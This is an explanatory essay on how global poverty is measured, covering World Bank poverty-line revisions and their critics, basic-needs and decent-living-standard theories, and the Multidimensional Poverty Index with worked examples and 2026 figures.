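The revision raised the Bank's estimate for 2022 from 713 million people to 838 million. The estimate rose by 111 million for Sub-Saharan Africa and fell by 45 million for South Asia, the latter mainly because of a new Indian survey. Households in India's earlier surveys had to recall everything they had consumed in the past 30 days. The new survey uses the past week for perishable goods and the past year for a few infrequent purchases, which helps people remember more.

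Better surveys had opposite effects in the two regions. India is no longer a low-income country, so its national line does not affect the international one, and higher recorded consumption simply moved more Indians above the international line. In West Africa, better surveys also helped raise the line itself. By the Bank's estimates for 2025, the revision cut South Asia's share of the world's extremely poor people from 19% to 12% and raised Sub-Saharan Africa's from 69% to 73%.

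Our World in Data separated the effect of the new line from the effect of the new income and price data. Before the revision, the Bank estimated that 692 million people were extremely poor in 2024. With the new data and a line raised only for inflation, the figure would have been about 540 million. The $3 line raised it to 817 million. About 277 million people were therefore counted as extremely poor only because the line had risen in real terms.

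In its latest figures, published in September, the World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world's population, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, and projects a rate of 9.8% for 2026. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* estimates that the rate was about 60% in 1950. Most of the fall since 1990 took place in China and India, and progress has stalled in the past decade.

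The World Bank's line is expressed in dollars per person per day at 2021 prices, but few people think of their budgets that way. In August 2026 the Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* restated it for a family of six, the typical size of an extremely poor household. Such a family is below the line if everything it consumes in a month is worth less than about $675 in 2026 prices. These are PPP dollars, so the family's food (including any it grows itself), housing, fuel and clothing are valued at American prices.

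### India's growth and the global count

When the Bank replaced its $1.08-a-day poverty line with one of $1.25 in 2008, its estimate of how many people were extremely poor in 2005 rose from 931 million to about 1.4 billion. The Bank attributed the increase to new information about the cost of living in developing countries. In his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Angus Deaton traced most of the increase to the choice of reference countries.

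India's poverty line was low for a country with its standard of living, and it had helped keep the global line low. By 2005 India was too rich to be among the fifteen poorest countries, so its line dropped out of the average. Suppose five countries have lines of $0.85, $1.25, $1.30, $1.40 and $1.45, which average $1.25. If the first country grows and leaves the group, the average rises to $1.35, although nobody has become poorer. India's growth raised the global line in the same way, which increased measured poverty in India and in the rest of the world. In India, the new global line came to 19.49 rupees a day, while the government's own lines were about 12 rupees in the countryside and 18 in towns.

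A country's growth can also lower the global line. Guinea-Bissau had 1.6 million people and an unusually high poverty line. If the price of cashews, its main export, rose enough to take it out of the group, the global line would fall. Deaton calculated that this would reduce the number of people counted as poor worldwide by more than twenty times the country's population. The method therefore violates the basic requirement that if poverty falls in one country and rises in none, global poverty should fall, and by no more than it fell in that country.

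He proposed including all the countries in the count and weighting each national line by the number of poor people who live there. India's line would have had about a third of the total weight and Guinea-Bissau's almost none. The Bank didn't adopt this. In 2015 it kept the same fifteen countries, which avoided the problem for that revision, and since 2022 it has used the median national line of low-income countries. *Assessing the Impact of the 2017 PPPs on the International Poverty Line* (Jolliffe, Mahler and colleagues, 2022) found that $2.15 was robust to changes in the set of countries.

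A median limits the influence of one extreme line, but countries still enter and leave the group, and each counts equally whatever its population. Azerbaijan, Benin, Nepal, Uzbekistan and Zimbabwe left before the 2025 revision. This made little difference to the international line because some of their national lines had been above the median and others below it. If all five had been below it, the international line would have risen for the reason Deaton gave.

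### What the line buys

In *How Not to Count the Poor* (2005), the economist Sanjay Reddy and the philosopher Thomas Pogge make a more fundamental objection, that the line has no defined content. They argue that two sums of money are equivalent only relative to some purpose, such as being adequately nourished. PPP dollars are supposed to buy the same everywhere, so Reddy and Pogge checked the line against US food prices. The Department of Agriculture's thrifty food plan cost $3.51 per person per day in 1999, or $2.27 in 1985 prices. That is more than twice the original line of $1, before any spending on rent or clothes.

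Reddy made a related criticism, that the line was too low to show the cost of escaping poverty in Latin America. Ravallion replied in *Which Poverty Line?* (2008) that it was never intended to measure poverty by Latin American standards. This is a fair answer, since the line represents the standards of the poorest countries, but it doesn't establish what those standards are. Low-income countries' lines differ by a factor of three, and their calorie requirements differ too, so the median line doesn't correspond to any particular diet or budget.

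Reddy and Pogge also object that PPPs reflect the spending of whole populations, including spending on goods that poor people never buy. Allen gives the example of mackerel, whose price enters Zimbabwe's PPP although the country is landlocked and its poor don't eat the fish. Prices in third countries also affect PPPs, so a change in Japanese property prices could, in principle, move an Indian household across the line. According to Global Policy Forum, a group that monitors the United Nations, Reddy and Pogge estimated that more realistic PPPs might raise poverty lines by 30 to 40% in many poor countries.

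To test whether poor people's spending patterns make a difference, Deaton and Dupriez recalculated the 2005 PPPs using the budgets of people near the global line. The results were very close to the ordinary PPPs. Using these budgets changes the PPP between two countries only if the goods that poor people buy more of are more expensive, relative to other goods, in one of the two. Food is relatively more expensive in poor countries than in rich ones, so the choice of budgets can matter when comparing Kenya with the United States, but it matters much less when comparing Kenya with Bangladesh.

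The poverty count depends mainly on price comparisons between poor countries. The Bank converts poor countries' lines into dollars, takes their average or median, and converts the result back into the currencies of mostly poor countries. If PPPs overstated what money buys in all those countries by 30%, the line and people's consumption would both be 30% too high in dollars, and the count would be the same. Errors that differ between poor countries don't cancel out. For 2005, the price programme had no usable data on rents in Africa and Asia, so it assumed that the amount of housing was proportional to national income. This made housing in Ghana look about twenty times cheaper than other goods. Deaton found that leaving rents out would have reduced the global count by more than 100 million people.

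Reddy and Pogge's best evidence is how much the poverty rates of individual countries changed when the Bank changed its method. In 1999, using 1985 PPPs, the Bank reported rates of 31.1% for Nigeria and 31.4% for Mauritania. A year later, using 1993 PPPs, it reported 70.2% and 3.8%. Bank researchers replied that the two methods gave nearly the same global rate for 1993, 29.4% and 28.2%. But as Reddy and Pogge pointed out, the line can be set under any new method so that it reproduces the old total. A matching total therefore doesn't show that the right people are being counted as poor.

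The problem persisted in later rounds. *Monitoring Global Poverty* finds that switching to 2011 PPPs changed the poverty rate by more than five percentage points in 26 of 103 countries. Deaton accepts that the broad decline in global poverty since 1981 appears with every set of PPPs and every poverty line. The Bank's figures are therefore good evidence that extreme poverty has fallen, but much weaker evidence for comparing its extent between two countries.

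### The Atkinson Commission

In 2015 the Bank asked the British economist Anthony Atkinson to lead a commission on how it should measure poverty until 2030. The commission advised it to stop revising the line. It recommended that the Bank fix the $1.90 line in each country's own currency, such as 151 naira a day for Nigeria in 2011, and then raise it only with that country's consumer prices. New rounds of PPPs and new national lines would no longer change the level. According to its report, *Monitoring Global Poverty*, $1.90 had "acquired an independent political status". Governments had promised to end extreme poverty by a set date, and a line that kept changing would make it hard to tell whether they had succeeded.

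In a cover note with the same title, *Monitoring Global Poverty* (2016), the World Bank agreed not to update the PPPs unless the methods behind them proved stable over at least two rounds. By 2022 Jolliffe and colleagues judged the methods stable, and the Bank moved to a line of $2.15, which changed the count for 2017 by only 15 million people. Tetteh Baah and Lakner, two of the Bank's economists, later reported that the 2021 PPPs were largely consistent with the previous round. The Bank could therefore argue that it had met its own condition on prices. That condition didn't cover changes to the national lines, which the commission had opposed and which caused most of the increase in 2025.

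The Bank maintains that the line still measures what it measured in 1990, poverty by the standards of the poorest countries. The principle is the same, but the $3 line buys about a quarter more than the $2.15 line did. To reduce the problems this causes, the Bank recalculates its whole series back to 1990 at each revision, so that all the figures use the same line. But a government that promised in 2015 to bring everyone above the line now has to reach a higher one.

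The commission also recommended a separate estimate based on the cost of basic needs, partly to show what the international line would buy. The Bank refused, arguing that it would be "paternalistic and disrespectful" to question how the poorest countries define poverty. This is a reasonable argument against overruling their lines, but the commission had proposed publishing the estimate alongside the existing count. Reddy and Pogge note that many of the 33 national lines behind the original international line came from sources other than poor countries' governments, including the Bank's own country reports.

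The Bank did accept another proposal, to publish a "societal" poverty line that rises with a country's living standards. In 2017 prices, this line was $1.15 a day plus half of median daily consumption, with a minimum of $2.15. In a country where the median person consumes $10 a day, the societal line is $6.15.

The commission also proposed an outside audit of the estimates, which the Bank rejected, and margins of error that covered errors in prices, population figures and surveys as well as sampling error. The Bank called the margins one of the most important recommendations, but said it didn't yet have the statistical capacity to calculate them. In March 2026 the Bank estimated that 846.8 million people were extremely poor in 2024. Six months later, after a new survey in South Asia and other updates, its estimate for 2024 was 824.3 million.

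## Are there needs that everyone has, and can they fix a threshold?

The World Bank's $3 line doesn't correspond to any particular set of goods. Advocates of basic needs instead begin by naming what everyone needs, then ask what a society must provide for people to have it. They treat income as only one way of getting it. To set a threshold like this, they have to show that some needs are universal and establish how much of each is enough, which has proved harder.

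### The basic-needs movement

In June 1976, delegates representing governments, employers and workers from 121 countries adopted a declaration on basic needs at the World Employment Conference in Geneva, held by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour. ODI's *Basic Needs* (1978), a briefing from a British research institute, reproduces the definition, which covers what a family must be able to consume (adequate food, shelter and clothing, and some furniture and household equipment) and the services a community must have, such as safe water, sanitation, public transport, health care and schools. The delegates asked governments to make these needs and employment an explicit priority in their national plans, and to let people take part in the decisions. They set no quantities and left each country to define its own needs and revise them as it developed, but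 no country was to define them as bare subsistence.

The basic needs movement grew out of disappointment with economic growth. Income per head in developing countries outside China rose by 3% a year between 1950 and 1975, but about 750 million people still could not afford an adequate diet. Taxing the gains from growth and investing them in the poor looked slow. In one simulation, a government that spent 2% of national income this way every year for 25 years raised the consumption of the poorest 40% by only 23% after forty years. *First Things First* (Streeten, Burki and colleagues, 1981), a book based on three years of work at the World Bank, argued that governments could do better by identifying the goods and services poor people lacked and making sure they got them. Sri Lanka, for example, had reached a life expectancy of 69 with an income per head of $200.

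They estimated that 2 to 3% of world income a year, spent efficiently, would end poverty by 2000. But three-quarters of the world's poor lived in very poor countries, where the annual cost would be about 15% of national income. They also warned against delivering goods one at a time. A village that gets piped water without drains may get more disease, and extra food does little for a child whose illness stops her absorbing it.

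ODI pointed out that unless a government also influences what people buy and what firms produce, a basic-needs policy is just a minimum-income policy. The minimum income then has to be high enough that people choose to buy everything on the list of basic needs. That is more than the list costs, for the same reason that the upper cost-of-basic-needs line is above the lower one.

Many governments of developing countries suspected rich countries of using the approach to interfere in their politics and to avoid talking about debt, commodity prices and aid. The approach also threatened powerful people in developing countries, since most versions required redistribution. Britain and some other donors feared that it would reduce growth. Its advocates had no agreed way to set the levels or decide whether wells or classrooms should come first when a country couldn't afford both. They recommended public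 participation but, according to ODI, barely explained how it would work.

Robert McNamara, the World Bank president who had backed the approach, left in 1981. *The Dynamics of the Lost Decade*, a book chapter on development in the 1980s, describes how the Bank then moved away from his policies, which it had come to see as harmful, while critics of development planning promoted markets instead. The debt crisis that began in Mexico in 1982 also left many governments little money for new public services.

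### From serious harm to a threshold

The movement had never properly explained what makes something a need. In *A theory of human need*, Doyal and Gough (1991) tried to do so without relying on what people say they want or what their culture approves of.

Doyal and Gough distinguish needs from wants by whether a person would come to serious harm without the thing. Someone with diabetes needs insulin even if she has never heard of it, but nobody needs a sports car just because they badly want one. They define serious harm as a severe loss of the ability to take part in one's society. People have very different goals, but nearly all of them involve other people, whether in work, worship, friendship or raising children. So everyone has reason to avoid this kind of harm, whatever else they value.

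Doyal and Gough argue that to take part in any society, a person needs physical health and autonomy, the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. Mental illness, a poor understanding of one's own culture and a lack of opportunities to act all reduce autonomy. The New Economics Foundation's *Basic human needs* (2014) summarises a later version of the theory, in which Gough distinguishes this everyday autonomy from critical autonomy, the ability to reflect on the conditions one lives in.

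Health and autonomy are too abstract to plan for, so Doyal and Gough list eleven "intermediate needs" that contribute to them everywhere:

- nutritious food and clean water
- protective housing
- a safe workplace
- a safe physical environment
- health care
- security in childhood
- close relationships
- physical security
- economic security
- safe birth control and childbearing
- basic education

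A satisfier is a good, service or practice that people in a given society use to meet a need. Soper explains in *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of the book of the same name, that the intermediate needs are the same in all cultures but their satisfiers vary.

The threshold for each intermediate need is the smallest amount that produces the best attainable health and autonomy. Suppose chest infections become rarer as a family warms its bedrooms from 10°C to 18°C, but no rarer after that. The threshold for warmth is then 18°C, and a warmer room may be pleasant but isn't a need. Gough calls needs satiable for this reason. He also calls them non-substitutable, because no amount of schooling makes up for a lack of water. Measures of income don't reflect this, because they count a dollar the same whatever it can buy.

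Finding the threshold requires two kinds of knowledge. Doctors, engineers and teachers know how goods affect health and learning in general, while the people whose needs are in question know how they live and what obstacles they face. Doyal and Gough want both groups to settle the details in open debate and revise them as they learn more.

Housing in Rwanda and Kyrgyzstan shows how this might work. In both countries a home has to keep out bad weather and disease-carrying pests, provide sanitation and avoid overcrowding. In Rwanda, where it is mild all year, this takes a sound roof and protection from mosquitoes, but hardly any heating. In Kyrgyzstan, where winters are far below freezing, a home also needs insulation and a stove that doesn't fill the room with smoke. Doctors can say how infections vary with temperature and crowding, while residents can say whether women feel safe walking to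 a shared toilet at night, or whether a family without room for guests stops taking part in village life. The required features and their costs differ between the two countries, but the need and the test for having enough are the same.

### Max-Neef's matrix, and capabilities

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef developed a different list with Antonio Elizalde and Martín Hopenhayn. Their English-language book, *Human Scale Development*, also appeared in 1991. They named nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. Each need is a row in a matrix with four columns, for what people are, have, do and interact with. A community fills in the 36 cells itself, usually in workshops.

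Max-Neef also sorted satisfiers by their effects on other needs. A food-aid programme typically meets one need. Breastfeeding meets a baby's need for subsistence and contributes to protection, affection and identity. An arms race is supposed to provide protection, but it damages subsistence and freedom as well as protection itself. A planner who only counts calories would miss these effects. The matrix can help a village work out what is wrong, but statisticians can't use it to count how many villagers are poor because it contains no quantities.

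Amartya Sen objected to judging people's lives by their possessions, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A wheelchair user may need a much higher income to get around as well as a neighbour who can walk. Sen therefore proposed judging lives by capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished.

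Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities, but the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed one with ten entries, ranging from life and bodily health to play and control over one's environment. She holds that governments must bring everyone up to a threshold in each, but leaves the exact level to each country's political process. In *Lists and thresholds*, Gough (2003) compared her theory with the one he had developed with Doyal. He found Nussbaum's vision of a good life richer, but thought that its foundations were weaker and that agreement on it across cultures was unproven. Doyal and Gough's shorter list has a clear advantage for setting a poverty line, because health researchers already measure much of what it requires.

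### Who decides, and how much?

When outsiders list what poor people need, one can reasonably ask why poor people shouldn't have the money and decide for themselves. Streeten and colleagues described four possible judges of need: experts who fix a physiological minimum, consumers who spend as they please, public authorities who provide services and steer private spending, and communities that take part in planning. They noted that opponents call the public authorities' role paternalistic, while sympathisers call it educational.

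Gough's main reply is that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances. A woman who has walked two hours a day for water all her life may not think to ask for a tap. Markets may not offer what she needs either, since she can't buy a sewer connection in a town without sewers. These are good arguments for public provision of water, schools and clinics. They are much weaker for food and clothing, where a family with money and a shop nearby usually knows better than an official what suits it.

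Another objection is that autonomy is a Western ideal. This isn't convincing for basic autonomy, because a monk in a closed order needs a sound mind and an understanding of his community's rules as much as a stockbroker does. The objection is stronger against critical autonomy, because elders in a traditional community may see young people's ability to question its customs as a threat rather than a need.

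However, Doyal and Gough can't easily drop critical autonomy, because a standard based on participation alone is lower in a more deprived society. Streeten and colleagues saw this problem in the work of Peter Townsend, a British sociologist who defined poverty as lacking the living conditions customary in one's society. They pointed out that, by this definition, there is no poverty where nearly everyone is deprived. If most girls in a district leave school at eight, a woman who can't read may still participate fully in local life. Her health might suffer somewhat, but only the critical autonomy standard clearly counts her illiteracy as an unmet need.

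The hardest objection is that a list of needs doesn't establish how much of each is enough. Streeten and colleagues thought it fairly clear when a society had met a basic need. That is true of preventing scurvy, but less so of education, where more learning may never stop adding to autonomy. Doyal and Gough's method works when the benefits of meeting a need more fully level off, and researchers can only find out whether they do by trying to quantify each need.

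### Decent living standards

Rao and Min (2017), in *Decent Living Standards*, proposed a universal list of material satisfiers, which Doyal, Gough and Max-Neef had not done. Their list covers what people must have to be healthy and take part in society, whereas multidimensional poverty indices mostly measure results. A good qualifies if it meets at least one basic need and doesn't harm anyone's ability to meet their own needs. It must also be either the only way to meet some need or the way an overwhelming majority prefers, in every country where people can get it and afford it.

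Alcohol would fail this rule even if everyone wanted it, because it damages health. People can be well nourished with or without meat, so the list specifies only nutrients, not a particular diet. Refrigerators qualify. Rao and Min admit that a family near a daily market can manage without one, but in the cities of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, ownership above a certain income is over 90% or approaching it. Cars generally fail, because buses and trains can do the same job and car ownership in rich countries is often below 85%.

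The refrigerator is on the list because people want one, but a theory of need was supposed to avoid relying on wants. If everybody who can afford a refrigerator buys one, that shows refrigerators are popular, but not that people without them are seriously harmed. Rao and Min respond that they require near-universal demand, which rules out most luxuries.

They set the levels in several ways. For food they relied on nutritional science. For health care they found no moral basis for a minimum length of life, so they used a method close to Doyal and Gough's and looked for the point at which more spending stops being associated with longer lives. The association was strongest where life expectancy was about 70 to 75, which suggested a minimum of $450 to $700 per person per year in PPP dollars. For education they found no clear relationship between spending and attainment, and chose nine years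 of schooling because most countries with a legal minimum require between nine and twelve. For housing they drew on official guidelines in Taiwan and South Korea, and on the roughly ten square metres per person at which the homes of middle-class Indians stop getting larger. The education and housing levels describe what governments and households already do, so they could have been lower in a society that required less schooling or built smaller homes.

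### How much energy does a decent life take?

In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues used the list to estimate the least energy needed to give everyone in the world a decent standard of living in 2050. They had to make many of the items more specific.

| Need | Rao and Min's minimum | Millward-Hopkins and colleagues' assumption |
|---|---|---|
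| Food | Nutrients set nationally; small refrigerator | 2,000–2,150 calories a day; cooker and fridge-freezer |
| Housing | 30 m² for up to three people, plus 10 m² for each extra person | 60 m² for four people |
| Water | 50 litres per person per day | The same, plus heating for 20 litres |
| Clothing | Enough for the climate; shared washing machines | 4 kg of new clothes per person per year |
| Schooling | Nine years | 10 m² of school floor per pupil |
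| Communication | Phone; television or internet device | Phone for everyone over ten; one laptop per household |
| Travel | Access to public transport, or a vehicle where essential | 5,000–15,000 km per person per year |

For each item, they multiplied the amount a person uses by the energy needed per unit, then added the results. Heating a litre of water takes between 96 and 220 kilojoules, depending mostly on the climate, so heating 20 litres a day takes between 0.7 and 1.6 gigajoules (GJ) a year.

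The total averaged 15.3 GJ per person per year, about the energy in 450 litres of petrol. This is final energy, which is energy in the form users receive, such as electricity or motor fuel. Food and travel took about 3 GJ each, while housing, health care and hygiene took about 1.5 GJ each. Rwanda needed 13.5 GJ per person and Kyrgyzstan 18.4 GJ, mainly because people in Kyrgyzstan need more heating and travel further. At these levels, world energy use would be over 60% lower than at the time of the study, even with a larger population.

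The result depends heavily on assumptions about technology and behaviour. In the main scenario, highly efficient new buildings replace every existing building in the world, vehicles approach the practical limits of engineering, and every household has four members. The scenario doesn't account for whether people could afford any of this. With households of three, more meat, more flying and larger homes, the total rose to about 24 GJ. With less advanced technology but the original lifestyle, it was 26 GJ. With both changes, it was about 40 GJ, more than two and a half times the original figure. All of these scenarios cover the same basic needs, so the list of needs alone can't determine how much energy the world requires.

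Hickel and Sullivan (2024) use updated estimates in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all* to argue that ending poverty doesn't require much growth in the world economy as a whole. A decent life takes 14.7 GJ per person with the most efficient technology now available, and 21.5 GJ with widely used good technology. For 8.5 billion people, that is 30 to 44% of the energy the world used in 2019. It also takes 3.3 to 4.7 tonnes of materials per person per year, or 29 to 42% of current use. The lower figure assumes vegetarian diets and a shift of just over half of car travel to public transport. Adding 40% to energy use to allow for a degree of inequality that the public would consider fair would still leave it well below today's level.

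They contrast this with raising every country's average household income to Denmark's level, which would require world output to at least quadruple. They also estimate that more than 80% of people now lack at least one part of a decent living standard. They extrapolated that figure from a study of countries with about two-thirds of the developing world's population.

Hickel and Sullivan's main historical example is China. The World Bank's method puts 88% of Chinese people in extreme poverty in 1981, while estimates that use Robert Allen's method of pricing necessities average only 5.6% for 1981 to 1990. By the second measure, poverty then rose to a peak of 68% during the market reforms of the 1990s, as the prices of necessities went up faster than incomes. Hickel and Sullivan attribute the low earlier rate to public provision and price controls. But the state also rationed grain and cooking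 oil in the 1980s, so families may not have been able to buy as much as they needed at the low official prices. The example is good evidence that the price of necessities matters, but weaker evidence that so few people lacked them.

Pritchett (2024) argues, against this view, that high GDP per head is in practice necessary for high material wellbeing, which he calls "a fact, but not a theorem". Hickel and Sullivan accept that poor countries need substantial industrial development and more production, but they deny that the world's total output has to grow much, provided that rich countries cut back on less necessary production and governments plan for needs directly. Pritchett's evidence comes from existing economies, whereas theirs shows what would be physically possible in a very different one. In existing economies, using enough energy does not ensure that everyone's needs are met. Millward-Hopkins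 and colleagues found that about 100 of the 119 countries they examined already used more energy per person than the study's minimum, including many where large numbers of people still lack a toilet or a clean stove.

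## How can one threshold combine health, schooling and living conditions?

Some people who lack a clean stove are also hungry and have children out of school, while others lack only the stove. A list of needs with a minimum level for each doesn't settle who is poor. One rule, which economists call the union approach, counts anyone who lacks anything on the list. If the list is long, that can be most of the population, including people hardly anyone would call poor. The intersection approach counts only people who lack everything on the list, so it misses a destitute woman who is healthy.

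In the working paper *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2009), which became a journal article in 2011, Alkire and Foster proposed a rule between these two, under which a person is poor if she lacks enough things at once. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) uses their method. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre that Sabina Alkire directs, have published the index every year since 2010.

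### From separate deprivations to one index

The analyst starts with a household survey and sets a cutoff for each indicator, such as six years of schooling. Anyone below the cutoff is deprived in that indicator. Each indicator also has a weight, and the weights add up to one. A person's deprivation score is the total weight of the indicators in which she is deprived:

cᵢ = Σ wⱼgᵢⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of indicator j, and gᵢⱼ is 1 if person i is deprived in it and 0 if not.

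A person is poor if their score is at least a second cutoff, k. Setting k no higher than the smallest weight gives the union approach, and setting it to one gives the intersection approach. The analyst then changes the score of everyone who isn't poor to zero, which Alkire and Foster call censoring. Censoring extends the focus axiom to deprivations, so measured poverty stays the same if someone who isn't poor gets an electricity connection.

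The incidence, H, is the headcount ratio, and the intensity, A, is the average score of the poor. The index is H × A, which equals the sum of poor people's scores divided by the total population. Alkire and Foster multiply the two because when a poor family loses its water supply, the intensity rises but the headcount ratio doesn't change.

The method records only whether a person is deprived in each indicator, so a household whose best-educated member had five years of schooling counts the same as one where nobody went to school. This loses information, but many living conditions come in categories with no natural unit. A surveyor can rank a flush toilet above a shared latrine but can't say how many times better it is. For indicators that do have units, Alkire and Foster provide versions of the index that use the size of each shortfall, or its square, as in the measures Foster developed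 with Greer and Thorbecke.

### The global MPI

The global MPI gives health, education and living standards a third of the weight each, and divides each third equally among that dimension's indicators.

| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Any child, or any adult under 70, with nutritional data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Child mortality | A child under 18 has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
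| Years of schooling | No member old enough to have finished six years of school has done so | 1/6 |
| School attendance | A school-aged child is out of school before the end of class eight | 1/6 |
| Cooking fuel | It cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Sanitation | Its toilet is inadequate or shared | 1/18 |
| Drinking water | It has no safe source within a 30-minute round trip on foot | 1/18 |
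| Electricity | It has none | 1/18 |
| Housing | The roof, floor or walls are not of durable material | 1/18 |
| Assets | It has no car and at most one of: radio, television, phone, computer, animal cart, bicycle, motorbike, refrigerator | 1/18 |

Everyone in a household has the same score, and k is one-third. Consider four people from different households:

| Person | Deprivations | Score |
|---|---|---|
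| Asha | Nutrition, school attendance | 1/3 |
| Bilal | Nutrition, years of schooling, electricity, sanitation, cooking fuel | 1/2 |
| Carmen | Cooking fuel, sanitation, water, electricity, housing | 5/18 |
| Dawit | None | 0 |

Asha and Bilal are poor, so H is 2/4, or 0.5. A is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12. The index is

0.5 × 5/12 = 0.208.

Carmen lacks five of the six living-standard items but isn't poor by this measure. If her only assets are a phone and a radio and the radio breaks, she is left with one asset. Her score then reaches 6/18, so she counts as poor, and the index for the four people rises from 0.208 to 0.292.

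In *Multidimensional Poverty and its Discontents*, Alkire (2010) gives several reasons for ignoring small numbers of deprivations. A family may cook with wood in a separate, well-ventilated kitchen, a millionaire may have had no schooling, an earth floor may suit the climate, or the survey may be wrong. These are good reasons not to call someone poor for lacking one thing. They are much weaker for Carmen, because her five deprivations are unlikely to all be harmless or mistaken. The low weight on each living-standard item excludes her from the poor as much as the cutoff does.

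Censoring also affects how much an improvement lowers the index. If Bilal's household gets enough to eat, his score falls to 1/3 and the index falls by 0.042. If Asha's household does, the index falls by twice as much, because she is no longer poor and her child's absence from school is no longer counted either.

An analyst can break the index down by region and, after identifying the poor, by indicator. In the example, undernutrition accounts for 40% of the index. Yobe and Sokoto are both among Nigeria's poorest states by the MPI, but according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), undernutrition and child deaths contribute more in Yobe, while a lack of water and electricity contributes more in Sokoto. A state government can use this breakdown to choose between clinics and wells, which it couldn't do with an overall poverty rate.

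### The 2026 figures

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (October 2026) estimates that 1.2 billion people are poor, or 18.9% of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries it covers. More than half of the poor are children. On a comparable basis, the number of poor people was 51.5 million higher than in the previous edition, the first increase since the index began in 2010.

The increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 13 of the 108 countries had new surveys. In the other 95, updated population estimates added 15.8 million people to the count of the poor, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). If 40% of a country's people were poor in its last survey and its population has since grown by a million, the count rises by 400,000, whether or not living conditions have changed.

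The remaining 35.7 million reflects changes in poverty rates, changes in population, and differences in which indicators the surveys covered. When a survey omits an indicator, analysts give its weight to the others in the same group. In a survey without nutrition data, child mortality carries the full third for health, so a child's death alone is enough for a household to count as poor. If the country's next survey does measure nutrition, the same death carries only a sixth of the total weight. Some households then stop counting as poor and others start to, even if nothing in their lives has changed.

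Nigeria recorded the largest increase of any country. After adjustments to make the surveys comparable, the share of Nigerians who were poor rose from 33% in 2021 to 38.7% in 2024, and their number rose by 17.9 million to 90 million. Without the adjustments, the 2024 figures are 48.7% and 113 million. The adjusted figures are the right ones for judging the trend, but they understate how many Nigerians are poor under the full current definition.

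Nigeria's adjusted index for 2024 was 0.208, the same as for the four people in the example. In Nigeria a smaller share of people were poor (39% against 50%), but those who were poor had a higher average score (about 54% against 42%).

Five of the 13 countries with new surveys significantly reduced the share of their people in poverty: Egypt, Nepal, Tajikistan, Angola and Zambia. In Angola and Zambia the number of poor people still rose, because the population grew faster than the poverty rate fell. UNDP considered population growth a major factor in the global increase, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026), but it probably isn't the whole explanation, since the share of people who were poor also rose. That share was 18.3% in the 2025 edition, according to *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries* (Alkire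 and Selden, 2026), although that edition covered 109 countries. There is good evidence that poverty rose in Nigeria, but the new count can't show whether it also rose in the 95 countries without new surveys.

### Should the deprivations be added up at all?

When UNDP launched the index in 2010, Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, criticised its weights in Oxfam's *Guest Blog*. He asked how anyone could contend that the death of a child was equivalent to having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and lacking basic household assets. The weights do imply this, because a child's death counts for 1/6 and the three material deprivations count for 1/18 each.

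Ravallion had made a similar criticism of the UNDP's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. He calculated that the index implicitly valued an extra year of life at very little in poor countries and at four to five times average annual income in rich ones. He expected users of the index to object if they knew this.

In *On multidimensional indices of poverty* (2011), Ravallion instead proposed separate indices for whatever matters most in a particular country. A government might publish its consumption poverty rate, child mortality and school attendance side by side. If it needed to combine them, he thought it should weight them by market prices when appropriate. Any other weights should reflect, as far as possible, the choices that well-informed poor people make rather than an analyst's opinion.

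Alkire replies that separate indicators don't show whether the same people suffer several deprivations at once. Suppose two villages each have four residents, all from different households. In the first, two residents are deprived in both nutrition and years of schooling, and the other two in neither. In the second, two are deprived only in nutrition and the other two only in schooling. Separate indicators are the same for both villages, with 50% deprived in nutrition and 50% in schooling. But by the global MPI, half of the first village is poor and nobody in the second is.

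The overlap matters because deprivations can make each other worse. Alkire cites an international commission on measuring social progress, which reported in 2009 that being both poor and sick reduces quality of life by far more than the sum of the separate effects. But the MPI reflects this only at the cutoff. Once someone counts as poor, another deprivation of a given weight adds the same amount to her score however many she already has.

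The argument about overlap is a strong reason to collect all the data from the same households, but it doesn't justify any particular weights. A statistical office could publish the overlaps without weights. Two indicators would take a table of four figures, but ten have 1,024 possible combinations, so the office would need some kind of summary. Alkire doesn't object to publishing the separate indicators as well. The remaining dispute is about how much should depend on the combined figure.

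She also points out that every national budget implicitly weights different aspects of welfare, often with little debate, while the MPI's weights are public and open to criticism. That is a good defence of weights in national policy, since a finance minister has to choose between spending on wells and on clinics. It is less persuasive for a global index, because nobody in the 108 countries chose its weights or has to use them to divide a budget.

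Market prices can't replace the weights entirely, because a child's life has no price and, as Alkire and Foster note, markets for many necessities are missing or work badly. A commentary from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, suggests following children to adulthood and giving more weight to the childhood deprivations that best predict who stays poor. Those weights would help decide what to spend money on, but they would measure something different, since the death of a child is a terrible harm to a family even if it has no effect on what the surviving children later earn.

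### Other weights and other cutoffs

The dispute over weights would matter less if different reasonable weights gave the same results. Alkire reports that she and her colleagues tested this on the original index, which covered 104 countries, by giving half the weight to health, education and living standards in turn, and a quarter to each of the other two. In 88% of pairs of countries, the same country was poorer under the original weights and all three alternatives. Among the 60 countries with an index of 0.05 or more, only five moved ten or more places in the ranking. But 14 of the 44 countries with lower values did, so the index is a poor guide to small differences between countries with little acute poverty.

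This stability is partly due to the enormous differences between countries. In the 2025 edition, 84% of people were poor in Chad and about 0.1% in Serbia, so almost any weights would show Chad as far poorer. Comparisons between similar places, or between two years in the same place, may be much less stable. Gaston Yalonetzky, who worked on the MPI tests, later studied counting measures more generally with Francisco Azpitarte and Jose Gallegos. According to the Life Course Centre, an Australian research centre, they found that comparisons can be highly sensitive to weights and cutoffs.

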